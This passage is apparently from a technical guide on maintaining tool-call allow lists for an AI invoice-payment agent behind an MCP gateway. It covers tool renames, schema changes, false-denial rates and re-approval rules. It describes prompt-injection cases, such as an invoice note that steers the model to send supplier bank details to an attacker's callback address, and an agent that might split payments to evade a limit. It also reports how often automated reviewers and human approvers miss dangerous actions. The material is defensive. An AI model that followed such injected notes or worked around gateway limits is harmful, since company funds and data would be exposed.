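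The publisher could make the change easier. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) advises publishers to raise the major version number for a breaking change and to keep the old definitions working for a while. The old send_payment would then still exist in version 3.0.0. The gateway would refuse it at first because of the new version number, but the owner could approve that version with the old limits and write an entry for make_payment later. If the owner forgets to write that entry, payments will stop again when the publisher removes the old name.

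A few weeks later, the server with the supplier register adds an optional argument to lookup_supplier:

```json
"callback_url": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Address that also receives the result of the lookup"
}
```

All the agent's earlier calls still work. The publisher may have added the argument for customers who want the result in another system. Ameur and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which an update to an error-tracking server added a region endpoint to 15 tools.

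But lookup_supplier is no longer read-only. An attacker could send an invoice with a note saying that all lookups must use a certain callback address for verification. If the model follows the note, the server sends the supplier's bank details to the attacker. The limits on send_email don't help, because the agent never sends an email. The gateway can't detect the transfer either, because the data goes directly from the supplier server to the attacker's address.

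What happens next depends on how the company wrote the entry.

| Call after the update | Entry with the tool's name only | Entry that also refuses unlisted arguments | Entry that also pins the version and definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| make_payment, with correct details | Refuses, wrongly | Refuses, wrongly | Refuses, wrongly |
| lookup_supplier, as before | Allows | Allows | Refuses until someone re-approves the tool |
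| lookup_supplier, with the attacker's callback address | Allows, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses |
| lookup_supplier, if its code secretly copies every result elsewhere | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Refuses until someone re-approves the tool, then allows, wrongly |

For lookup_supplier, the middle option blocks the new argument without interrupting the old calls, but it would not detect a changed default or a rewritten description. Pinning detects both, though it stops supplier lookups for a morning. During that time, the agent has no trusted source for the account numbers, so it can't prepare payments either.

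The company will probably discover the renamed payment tool within days, because invoices stay unpaid. If the allow list entry contains only the tool's name, the leak through the callback address could continue for months, because each lookup succeeds, the agent pays the right supplier, and the call is recorded as "allow". The attacker's address is in the recorded arguments, but someone has to search them for an argument the tool didn't have when the owner approved it.

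## Counting and handling refusals of legitimate calls

When the payments server renamed send_payment, the gateway began to refuse the finance department's legitimate payments. Before changing the list, the company needs to know how often such false denials occur and how much work they hold up.

### Refusals per call and per task

The false denial rate per call is the share of needed calls that the gateway refuses. The rate per task is the share of legitimate tasks in which the gateway refuses at least one needed call. A call counts as needed only if the agent could not do the task properly without it, so refusing one of the surplus calls that Zhang and colleagues observed is not a false denial.

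The rate per task is usually higher, because each call is another chance of a refusal. If the rate per call is p, a task needs n calls and the refusals are independent, then:

```text
rate per task = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

At 1% per call and 20 calls, this gives 1 - 0.99^20, or about 18%.

| Rate per call | 5 calls per task | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
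| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

In practice, false denials are rarely independent. If the list omits a tool, a task that uses it several times has several false denials, while other tasks have none. Suppose 100 tasks of 20 calls each have 20 false denials in total, which is again 1% of calls. If the denials come four to a task, they affect only five tasks.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* has an example of this clustering. A list of permitted tools stopped 10.1% of legitimate calls in runs of mostly three to five calls. If the refusals had been independent, they would have affected 27% to 41% of tasks, but they affected only 16.2%.

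Refusals can also cluster in time, which is worse for the company than having them spread out. The invoice agent makes about 1,500 calls a month, so 15 false denials are 1%. After a tool is renamed, those 15 could be all of one morning's payments. The company should check the daily rate as well as the monthly average.

### Estimating the rate from refusal records

The decision records contain every refusal the gateway made, but someone who knows the work has to judge which ones were mistakes. The invoice agent has few enough refusals for that person to check them all, but in a larger system they need to check a sample.

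Suppose a company's agents make one million calls a month and the gateway refuses 10,000 of them. A reviewer samples 400 refusals at random and finds that 100 were false denials. The estimated total for the month is therefore about 2,500 false denials, or between 2,100 and 2,900 allowing for sampling error. The other 7,500 or so refusals were justified, which leaves about 992,500 calls that the gateway allowed or should have allowed, so the false denial rate is about 0.25% per call. The true rate is somewhat higher, because some of the allowed calls were surplus. To estimate the rate per task, the reviewer should sample tasks at random instead of refusals.

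An agent may send the same refused call five times, which makes one problem look like five. The reviewer should first group attempts with the same task, tool and arguments. Checking a few refusals under every reason code also helps, since a random sample can miss a rare but serious problem.

The reviewer needs a standard other than the list itself. *NOMOS* tested rules for an airline's agent. The written policy forbids changing the flights in a basic-economy booking but lets the customer change cabin, and the compiled rule refused both changes. A hand-written set of rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found four false refusals only when they audited individual refusals against the policy.

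### Shadow mode and its blind spots

In shadow mode, the software runs the check and records its verdicts but lets every call through. The company can see what the list would have refused, including calls late in a task that the agent might never have reached after a real refusal. The list gives no protection meanwhile, so the company should give the invoice agent a test bank account or keep enforcing the account rule.

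*NOMOS* similarly applies new rules to recorded runs in which the agent completed its task, and flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool. In a telecoms test, this exposed a rule that had passed every structural check but would have refused 47 of 49 calls to send_payment_request.

Recordings can also make a rule look worse than it is, because a live agent may recover from a refusal. One airline rule would have refused five of six recorded bookings, mostly because the agent had not asked the customer to confirm each change separately. With the gate running, the agent could ask again, and it completed at least as many airline tasks as it did without the gate.

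Some needed calls appear in neither the refusal records nor the shadow verdicts:

- The model never writes a call to a tool that it doesn't know about.
- Some work, such as correcting last year's invoices, may not come up during the trial.
- The agent may skip a step because its instructions say that the tool is unavailable.
- Clerks may have stopped giving the agent tasks that it used to fail.

One of the airline rules covered a tool that no successful recorded run had called, so the replay could not test it. The company has to look for such gaps outside the agent's records. For example, it can list overdue invoices with no recorded refusal and ask the clerks which suppliers they now pay by hand.

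### How much legitimate work a list blocks

An allow list can block legitimate work when its author did not foresee a tool that the work needs. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a language model wrote a separate plan for each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, given only the instructions, the user's request and the catalogue of tools. The plans covered 91.5% of the calls in recorded runs without attacks, but every call in only 84.9% of those runs. A list of the planned tools blocked 16.2% of the 76 tasks reserved for the final test. Most of the blocked tasks needed a tool that the plan left out, so better argument limits would not have helped them.

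Adding stricter checks stopped more attacks and interrupted more legitimate work.

| What the system checked | Legitimate tasks with a stopped or flagged call | Attacks that reached a harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 45.7% |
| Tools | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Tools and arguments | 32.9% | 4.3% |
| Tools, arguments and order of steps | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Tools, except those that only read the user's own data | 8.8% | 9.6% |

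The last row suggests letting the agent read the user's own data without this check, which almost halved the number of interrupted tasks without letting more attacks reach a harmful step. However, when the researchers also exempted a tool that fetches web pages from the full set of checks, attack success rose by 3.7 percentage points, because a web address can carry data out. lookup_supplier could also carry data out after its publisher adds a callback address, so a read tool should be exempt only while its definition matches the approved one.

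These figures come from recorded runs of GPT-4o and may overstate the work lost, because the agent could not try another permitted way to complete the task. The evidence from live runs is mixed. AgentDojo includes a defence in which a model selects the tools before the agent starts. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 69.7% of the 76 tasks under this defence and 67.1% without it. But when *NOMOS* tested the same defence on banking tasks with a smaller open-weight model, completion fell from 79.2% to 58.3%.

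A list can also forbid a tool outright when only some of its uses are dangerous. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested agents that diagnose network faults and can change device configurations. In ten of their 130 scenarios, the company had already approved the change. Three small models each ran these ten, and a static list refused all 30 changes. A gate allowed all 30 after comparing the tool, device, configuration, maintenance window and change number with those in the approval record.

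The static list blocked the configuration tool in every scenario by design, so its result doesn't show how often allow lists in general refuse approved work. The gate's result is more useful, because the same gate refused all 90 test calls in which Shayoni and colleagues had made part of the approval record wrong. The gate relies on a correct approval record that an attacker can't change. For the invoice agent, removing send_payment would be like the static list, while checking the supplier register and the open invoice is closer to the gate.

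A third source of lost work is a rule that limits where a value may come from. *NOMOS* mainly permits actions on targets that the user named, such as a recipient or a web address. Its banking rule also accepts payees in the account's history. The researchers ran agents live in four areas, without attacks.

| Area | Tasks completed without the gate | With the gate | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
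| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 |

The first two losses could be due to chance, since these areas had only 20 and 16 tasks, but the other two are too large for that. The researchers attribute most of the pattern to how often legitimate work depends on a target that the agent finds by reading. For example, a Slack user might ask the agent to summarize an article that a colleague posted. The user has not given the article's address, so the rule treats fetching it the same as following an attacker's link.

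On Slack, an earlier version of the rule was looser because part of it looked for an argument that some tools did not have, and so had no effect. With that version, the agent completed 57.1% of tasks, but 14.3% of attacks succeeded. With that part repaired, the agent completed 14.3% of tasks and no harmful call ran.

The invoice agent also learns which suppliers to pay by reading, since the clerk doesn't name them. A rule that accepted only accounts in the clerk's request would refuse nearly every payment. Checking against the supplier register avoids this for registered suppliers, but someone has to register a new supplier before the agent can pay it.

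### What the agent should receive after a refusal

A bare message such as "Error: request failed" could mean that the bank is offline, an argument has the wrong format or the payment is forbidden. The model may reasonably try again and, if that fails, try another tool. *NOMOS* describes two attacked runs in which the gate refused every write the agent attempted, with 82 refusals in total, until the conversation was too long for the model's input. Those refusals included reasons, so giving a reason does not stop every loop.

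The gateway could return this after refusing the payment to the forged account:

```json
{
  "executed": false,
  "reason": "account_not_registered",
  "message": "The account is not the registered account of supplier S-2071.",
  "retry": "no",
  "alternative": "Put the invoice on hold and report it to the finance clerk.",
  "record_id": "rec-88213"
}
```

The first field indicates to the model that no money has moved. The reason code should keep its meaning when someone rewrites the message. The record number lets the clerk find the full decision.

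Whether a retry can help depends on the reason:

| Reason code | Can a retry help? | What the agent may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| invalid_arguments | Yes, after correcting the call | Send the corrected call once |
| check_failed | Yes, later | Wait, then send the same call |
| definition_changed | Only after re-approval | Report the problem to the tool's owner |
| no_valid_entry | Only if the owner adds an entry | Use a permitted tool or report the problem |
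| account_not_registered | Not with this account | Put the invoice on hold and report it |

Suggesting an alternative matters because an agent can identify why the gateway refused a call and still fail to choose a useful next step. In an example from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking for confirmation again, and the gate refused because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent had the rule's code, but it told the customer that it couldn't complete the booking and passed the case to a person. A suggestion to ask for confirmation again might have saved the booking.

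The refusal message should not help the agent evade the rule. If it says only that payments above 500 euros need approval, the agent may split the invoice into smaller payments, so the message should suggest waiting for the clerk.

Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that a refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. For the invoice agent, three refusals on one invoice could put that invoice on hold while the agent starts a new session for the next one.

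### Human approval for exceptions

Some unusual calls may be legitimate, such as a payment above the limit. The gateway holds these for a person to approve or reject. It should refuse a payment to an unregistered account outright, because a clerk in a hurry might approve it.

For a held payment of 900 euros, the clerk's screen could show the following.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the gateway held the payment | The amount is above 500.00 EUR |
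| Supplier and account | S-2071, account 40112298, which matches the register |
| Invoice | INV-5602, 900.00 EUR outstanding, with a link to the original |
| Anything unusual | The supplier's last ten invoices were all under 400 EUR |
| What approval permits | This payment only, until the end of the day |

The gateway should fill in this screen from the call and the company's own records, because an explanation by the model could repeat an attacker's story more persuasively. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and tool results from the reviewing model's input, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A clerk does need to see the invoice, but it should be shown as an outside document rather than summarized by the agent.

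The clerk can approve this one payment to S-2071, but raising the limit for all payments is up to the owner, because it changes the allow list and so what the agent may do in future. A "don't ask again" button lets the clerk make both decisions at once, just when they most want to get on with other work. If the company offers lasting permissions at all, requests for them should go to the owner with a narrow scope and an expiry date.

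### When people approve almost everything

The best public figures on approval habits come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them because it sells an automated replacement for approval prompts. An earlier Anthropic post reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a few larger decisions. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

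Anthropic got stronger evidence from an experiment in which it had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

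The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who pays real money. A shell command is also harder to judge than a payment whose account and amount are on the screen. Still, a clerk who gets dozens of prompts a morning may not notice the bad one. If one invoice in five is above the limit, 300 invoices a month produce 60 prompts, or only about three per working day. The company could also test its clerks by occasionally adding a held payment with a wrong amount, which the gateway would refuse whatever they answered.

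The version of the automated reviewer that Anthropic first described wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it missed an action, it had often identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Its fast first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of the employees' calls.

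If 0.4% of legitimate calls are blocked and the calls are independent, 55% of 200-call sessions will have at least one false block. Anthropic considers this tolerable because the agent usually finds another way, so a false block adds one retry. A separate stress test with requests of varying clarity had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarizes the test, reports that 19.8% of safe actions were blocked and 81.0% of risky ones were missed. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered only 253 actions and another Claude model did the initial grading.

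For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. For the invoice agent, improving the rules is the safer way to reduce the number of prompts. If routine invoices from one supplier are always around 600 euros, the owner can set a higher limit for that supplier, so the clerk has more time for exceptions.

A model could help sort the refusals without making the final decision on payments. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a reasoning model reviewed calls that the full set of checks had stopped or flagged. It approved 23 of 73 legitimate calls and one of 238 malicious ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. It had no access to the results of earlier tool calls, which kept attackers' text away from it but also prevented it from checking where an account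 number came from. The researchers did not test attacks written to persuade the model.

### How refusals lead to wider permissions

A false denial can weaken security when somebody fixes it in a hurry. Suppose fourteen suppliers are waiting to be paid because make_payment isn't on the allow list. An administrator can solve the problem at once by allowing every tool on the payments server. This permits far more than the one missing tool, but nobody has a reason to look at the setting again once the payments go through.

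This problem is older than AI agents. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) found that administrators' fixes for refusals of legitimate access introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of the cases studied. Many of these misconfigurations came from administrators changing settings by trial and error until the refusal stopped. Xu and colleagues argue that one basic cause is that many systems' error messages give administrators too little information to find a precise fix.

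Users of coding agents also grant broad permissions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. These figures don't show how many users were reacting to unnecessary prompts, but *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) predicts that users will quickly switch off blanket restrictions that get in the way of work.

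The decision record can make a narrow repair easier. If it shows that the supplier, account and amount all passed and only the tool's name failed, the owner can give make_payment the limits that send_payment had. *Multiview*, a system for diagnosing such refusals, proposes several possible repairs that each grant as few permissions as possible, and reports how each would affect access to the rest of the system.

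The clerks' separate route for urgent invoices also helps with time pressure, because the administrator doesn't have to choose between leaving a supplier unpaid and allowing an unreviewed tool. Any temporary permission should expire within a day or so.

### Ten refusals of the invoice agent

The right response depends on why the gateway refused the call. In this example, the company's currency server also offers a tool called get_exchange_rate, which the agent's list doesn't include.

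| Refused call | Reason code | What the reviewer finds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. send_payment, 320 euros to 77350164 | account_not_registered | The supplier says that it has not changed banks | Correct |
| 2. draft_payment to the same account | account_not_registered | The agent tried another tool after the first refusal | Correct |
| 3. send_email with bank details to an unknown address | recipient_not_registered | A note in the invoice asked for them | Correct |
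| 4. make_payment with correct details | no_valid_entry | The publisher renamed send_payment | Stale entry |
| 5. lookup_supplier, called as before | definition_changed | The publisher added an optional argument | Stale entry |
| 6. send_payment, 180 euros to a new account | account_not_registered | The supplier confirmed the change by phone, but nobody updated the register | Stale entry |
| 7. get_exchange_rate for Swedish kronor | no_valid_entry | The company has its first Swedish supplier | Missing entry |
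| 8. send_email to the purchasing department | recipient_not_registered | The agent needs to ask whether some goods arrived, but it may write only to suppliers | Missing entry |
| 9. send_payment for supplier S-2017 | supplier_not_registered | The model swapped two digits of S-2071 | Agent error |
| 10. send_payment with the amount "240,00" | invalid_arguments | The schema requires a number, but the model wrote text | Agent error |

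Rows 4 to 8 are false denials. In row 6, the entry is fine, but the supplier record it relies on is out of date, so the register needs updating. The gateway was right to refuse the calls in rows 9 and 10, because the model had made a mistake in each, so the list should not be changed to accept them. The model can correct the calls, and if it keeps making the same mistake, the developer should improve the tool's description or the agent's instructions.

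The reason code alone is not enough to sort these refusals. Rows 1 and 6 have the same code, but one call is fraudulent and the other is a legitimate payment. Rows 4 and 7 also share a code but need different reviews. The owner can approve make_payment after comparing it with the old tool, while get_exchange_rate needs a full review because it gives the agent a new capability.

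## Keeping the list current and budgeting the work

The invoice agent's list now needs an entry for make_payment, a decision about the callback address in lookup_supplier and a review of get_exchange_rate. More changes will follow, so the company needs a routine with a named person responsible for each step, and an estimate of the hours the routine will take.

### The maintenance cycle

| Step | Who does it | Usual time limit | Time limit when payments have stopped |
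|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the change | The gateway, which alerts its administrator | Every night and on every call | At the first refused payment |
| Decide whether it needs re-approval | Software applies a fixed rule, and the administrator handles unclear cases | One working day | One hour |
| Review the change | A developer compares the definitions, and the tool's owner approves the entry | Five working days | Four hours |
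| Try the new entry in shadow mode | The administrator | One week of normal work | One hour, with recorded calls |
| Switch over, with a way back | The administrator, while a clerk watches the first payments | After the morning's run | The same day |
| Remove unused and expired entries | The owner decides, and the administrator removes them | Once a month | Minutes, if a tool is dangerous |

These limits are suggestions for a company of this size. CERT NZ's *Application allowlisting*, guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency team, also calls for an emergency change process for when an allow list blocks a critical program. The owner needs a deputy, because otherwise payments could stop for a week while the owner is on holiday.

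The administrator should be able to withdraw a permission at any time without approval, because this only reduces what the agent can do. Adding or widening a permission requires the owner's approval, much as Progent requires approval only for expansions. In an emergency, the owner can approve a temporary entry for make_payment before the full review.

If the company runs the payments server itself, it may not need an emergency entry. The administrator can restart the approved version 2.3.1, which restores payments in minutes and leaves time for a normal review.

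### Detecting a change

An MCP server can notify its clients when its list of tools changes. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a study of hidden text in tool definitions, points out that this notification only prompts the client to fetch the list again. The protocol does not require anyone to approve the changed definitions, and a server can change them without sending a notification.

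The gateway should therefore fetch the definitions itself every night and compare them with the approved hashes. It already does this on every call, but a nightly comparison gives the owner a few hours to review any change before the clerk starts the agent. It also covers tools the agent rarely calls, so a change to a tool for year-end work doesn't go unnoticed until December.

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has an optional function called detectToolDrift. The code, which Socket reproduces, hashes each tool's title, description and input schema, and lists any tools added, removed or changed. It does not determine which changes need a person's approval.

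### Three rules for re-approval

The simplest rule, pinning, requires re-approval after any change to a definition. The compatibility rule requires re-approval only if a change makes a previously valid call invalid. Ameur and colleagues propose a third rule, SchemaCaps, which requires re-approval when a change may give the agent new authority. Web browsers similarly disable an extension if an update adds a permission.

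| Change to a tool | Pinning | Compatibility | SchemaCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in the description | Re-approve | Accept | Accept |
| New optional argument, where the old schema allowed no others | Re-approve | Accept | Re-approve |
| New required argument, where the old schema allowed no others | Re-approve | Re-approve | Re-approve |
| An optional argument becomes required | Re-approve | Re-approve | Accept |
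| A different default value in the schema | Re-approve | Accept | Re-approve |
| New code behind the same definition | Accept | Accept | Accept |

A software update can meet the usual standard of compatibility and still require the owner to review the allow list. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer, the agent could choose a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let it choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a company's rule about permitted commands might assume a particular shell, and the agent could now choose another.

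SchemaCaps accepts changes in the first row because it doesn't compare descriptions. This is a weakness, since a publisher could put a malicious instruction for the model in a description. Ameur and colleagues also warn that a dishonest server operator could change the server's code and hide the change behind a harmless edit to the description. Pinning would at least bring that release to a person's attention.

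### The callback address, step by step

Ameur and colleagues state both rules as comparisons of sets. S is the old schema, S' is the new one, and [S] is the set of calls that S accepts. K is the set of arguments that carry authority, and π_K[S] is the set of value combinations that these arguments can take in calls that S accepts.

```text
Compatibility:  accept the change if [S] ⊆ [S']
SchemaCaps:     accept the change if π_K[S'] ⊆ π_K[S]
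```

The first rule requires everything that was possible before to remain possible, and the second forbids anything new from becoming possible.

Suppose the old schema of lookup_supplier accepts only a supplier number. The new one also accepts callback_url, an optional argument that can contain any text.

1. The software lists the arguments in both schemas: supplier_id and callback_url.
2. It treats both as carrying authority, because nobody has marked either as harmless.
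3. For supplier_id, the possible values are the same before and after, so this argument passes.
4. For callback_url, the only possibility before was that the call left it out. A call may now leave it out or give any address.
5. An address such as "https://collect.example" is in the new set but not in the old one. The test fails, and the gateway suspends lookup_supplier until the owner decides.

The compatibility rule would accept the same update, since a call with only a supplier number is still valid.

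The owner can approve the new version as it is, approve it with tighter limits or refuse it. Tighter limits are best for the invoice agent. The entry can accept the new version but require calls to leave out callback_url, so supplier lookups resume and the bank details stay in the company.

This test can miss a newly added argument because JSON Schema, the format of these definitions, by default allows arguments that the schema doesn't mention. If the old schema of lookup_supplier allowed them, then any value of callback_url was already valid before the update, even if the server ignored it, so SchemaCaps would accept the change. A company that uses this rule should therefore make the gateway refuse unlisted arguments, and compare the old and new schemas as if both refused them too.

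Some schemas also link arguments, for example by requiring either an invoice number or a file path. Testing one argument at a time could then miss a new combination, such as a call with neither, so SchemaCaps suspends the tool and leaves the decision to a person. It does the same if the server changes the tool's label from read-only to something riskier.

By default, SchemaCaps treats every argument as carrying authority, which leads to questions about harmless ones such as the number of results per page. A company can mark those as harmless in its own file, but marking the wrong argument creates a gap in the check. Ameur and colleagues also tried to recognise the important arguments from their names. By the researchers' own judgement, a quarter of the arguments this method flagged were not important, and it found at most 60% of those that were.

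### What each rule costs in practice

To compare the rules, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and compared each release with the next one in their sample. They counted how often each rule would have required re-approval of a tool that existed in both releases.

| Rule | Re-approvals | Compatible widenings accepted without a question |
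|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | 0 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |

Publishers also added 907 tools, which need approval under every rule.

Of the 2,004 re-approvals under full pinning, 807 concerned only a new title or description. In the last two rows, SchemaCaps needed only 28 more re-approvals than compatibility, but compatibility accepted 412 changes without re-approval that let calls contain something new. The totals are close because SchemaCaps accepted 323 other updates, which broke some old calls without adding authority.

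Most of the 412 widenings may have been harmless. Ameur and colleagues checked arguments by hand and found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with real authority, such as a web address a tool sends data to or the project a call changes. They have not measured how many of the 645 questions an owner would consider unnecessary, and they acknowledge that this many questions could still lead people to approve without reading.

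The important changes were also concentrated in a few servers. The name-based method flagged 84 compatible changes, all in six third-party servers, with 62 of them in just two. One had added two file-path arguments to each of 37 tools. A company that uses neither server would see far fewer such changes. The sample consisted of official reference servers and popular third-party ones that run on the user's own machine, so the rates may not apply to remote servers.

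The rule itself needed a correction. In an artificial benchmark, the version the paper's reviewers saw silently accepted 27 changes that added authority. In most of these, a required argument or one with a default value had disappeared. The repaired version accepted none of the 27, and none of another set generated in the same way. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but the researchers designed both the rule and the benchmark. A company that writes its own schema comparison should expect similar mistakes.

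In a staged test, none of the rules stopped a harmful call after a tool's behaviour had changed behind the same definition.

### Eight clients and scanners

At the end of September 2026, Ameur and colleagues checked whether eight agent products require re-approval when a tool gains authority. To test the products they could run, they built a server whose read_file tool changed during a session. The tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained a web address as an argument.

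| Product | What happens to the approval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP software kit for TypeScript | The new schema takes effect without a comparison | Test |
| MCP software kit for Python | The same | Test |
| Vercel AI SDK | The same by default, but the optional function reports a change | Test |
| VS Code | The approval continues, because it depends on the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | Permission rules match the tool's name | Documentation |
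| Claude Desktop | Unknown | Documentation |
| Cursor | Unknown | Documentation |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | No warning, because it compared only the description | Test |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined from documentation required re-approval for the wider tool. Documentation is weaker evidence than a test, and any of these products may have changed since. For now, a company that wants one of the stricter rules should build it into its own gateway.

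### Why past changes are a poor guide

An owner with little time might want to watch only the servers that change most often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this idea with 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry taken over 89 days, during which the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers.

Within 30 days, 11.9% of the records changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description. This is much lower than Kraishan's 51.1%, which covered a longer period and only servers with more than one version. Three quarters of the servers never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

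Watching the busiest servers worked badly when Bharti tried it, even though those figures seem to support it. He ranked the servers by their changes in the first part of the period and selected the top 5%. These included only about 20% of the known servers whose description later changed, or about 10% if new servers are counted as well.

One reason is that only 5% of the servers had changed their description before, so the ranking stopped being informative almost immediately. The other is that about half of the later changes came from servers that had just joined the registry and had no history to rank. Servers changed most often in their first weeks.

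Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, and also reviewing the whole catalogue at regular intervals. For the full registry, rechecking changed descriptions would take about 39 checks a day. Reviewing the whole catalogue would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if monthly. Bharti sells a scanner of this kind, but he has published the data behind these figures.

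An earlier version of the paper estimated about 20 checks a day from the share of servers that had changed. That was half the real number, because it left out new servers and counted a server only once even if it had changed five times. A company planning its own work should count the changes in its records, not the number of tools that have changed.

However, the study's 11.9% doesn't measure how many allow list entries go out of date in a month. Like Kraishan's census, the study covers registry records, which don't contain the tool definitions that an allow list depends on.

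The recommendation still suits the invoice agent because it doesn't depend on the exact rate. Comparing hashes takes almost no work for a few servers, so there is no reason to leave any out. The regular review covers what comparing hashes can't detect, such as a permission the agent no longer needs or an owner who has left. *Allowlist Authorized Software*, a control from the Center for Internet Security, calls for reassessing a software allow list "bi-annually, or more frequently". The send_payment entry's six-month expiry date fits this if "bi-annually" means twice a year.

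### Trying the new entry

A new entry can block calls it should allow or allow calls it should block, so the administrator should test it before it takes effect. For make_payment, the quickest way is to take last month's decision records for send_payment, replace the tool's name and check them against the new entry. Every payment that went through should pass again, and the attempt to pay 320 euros to account 77350164 should fail for the same reason as before.

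Recorded calls don't include new kinds of requests, so a week of shadow mode is better when there is time. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to run one gateway rule this way while the others stay in force. The gateway also counts the requests whose verdict the new rule would have changed.

AWS recommends enforcing a rule after this count has stayed at zero, which makes sense for a prohibition. For a new permission, the count should be above zero, because each changed verdict is a refused call that the permission would allow. Someone should read those calls. If the count is zero, the new entry would not affect the agent's current work.

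The count can also be misleading when an update needs two new rules, because AWS tests each trial rule separately against the rules in force. For example, if the administrator adds a permission for make_payment and a prohibition on payments to unregistered accounts, the permission's count would include payments that the prohibition would later block.

In shadow mode, the gateway logs the new permission without applying it. It still rejects make_payment, so the clerks have to pay suppliers by hand. The urgent procedure therefore uses recorded calls instead of a week of live ones.

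### Switching over and back

The administrator should switch after the morning's run, when no payment is in progress. The new entry becomes part of version 13 of the list.

In AWS's gateway, an administrator can undo a new rule in a few seconds by returning it to log-only mode. This is safe for a rule that permits calls, since the gateway will refuse those calls again, but doing it to a rule that prohibits calls removes the protection. The gateway has a similar setting for all rules together, and an administrator who changes it by mistake turns off all enforcement, including the limit on payments.

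Going back to an older version of a tool is risky because the same call can do something different. In another test of GitHub's create_repository tool, Kim and Kang used a standard update procedure to replace all four copies of the server with the older version while calls waited for approval. Every waiting call then became a request for a public repository. Similarly, in Azure's MCP server, a call that left public network access off under one test release turned it on under the release before it.

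Kim and Kang's remedy lets a waiting call move to another version only if someone had already approved that version for the call when the model wrote it. The invoice agent can use a simpler method. It has about three held payments a day, so the gateway can cancel them before any switch in either direction, and the agent can resubmit them afterwards.

The old version should stay available for a week or two, unless the update fixed a security flaw. In that case, it is safer to stop the tool and let the clerks pay by hand until the new version works.

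### Removing entries

Each month, the administrator can list the entries with no allowed call in the last 90 days. Some of them may be for work that comes up once a year, so the owner should suspend an unused entry first, then delete it if nobody has missed it by the next regular review.

The system can remove expired entries automatically, as AWS recommends, but it should warn the owner a month before. Otherwise the clerk would mistake the removal of send_payment on 5 April for a fault. Removal may also be slower than expected. In a setup AWS describes, the software on developers' machines typically fetches the list of approved servers every 24 hours, so a withdrawn server could keep running for a day. To stop a dangerous tool sooner, the administrator should block the call at the gateway or cancel the tool's credential.

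### A monthly budget

The pilot's results can be used to estimate the work roughly. Suppose a larger company uses many third-party servers that publish a total of 40 releases a month. In the pilot, 228 comparisons between third-party releases led to 1,895 re-approvals under full pinning, or 8.3 per release, and 605 under SchemaCaps, or 2.7 per release. At those rates, 40 releases would require about 332 re-approvals a month under full pinning and 106 under SchemaCaps. If each takes five minutes, the work would take about 28 hours a month under full pinning and 9 hours under SchemaCaps.

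These figures leave out added tools. Under default deny, the gateway refuses new tools, so nobody has to review one until someone wants to use it. A renamed tool is an exception, because it appears as one removed tool and one added tool.

The estimate also needs the time that staff lose to false denials. While a tool waits for re-approval, the gateway refuses its calls. Suppose this blocks needed work in one case out of ten, and that each such case costs staff an hour, for example to find the cause and pay a supplier by hand. Then:

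```text
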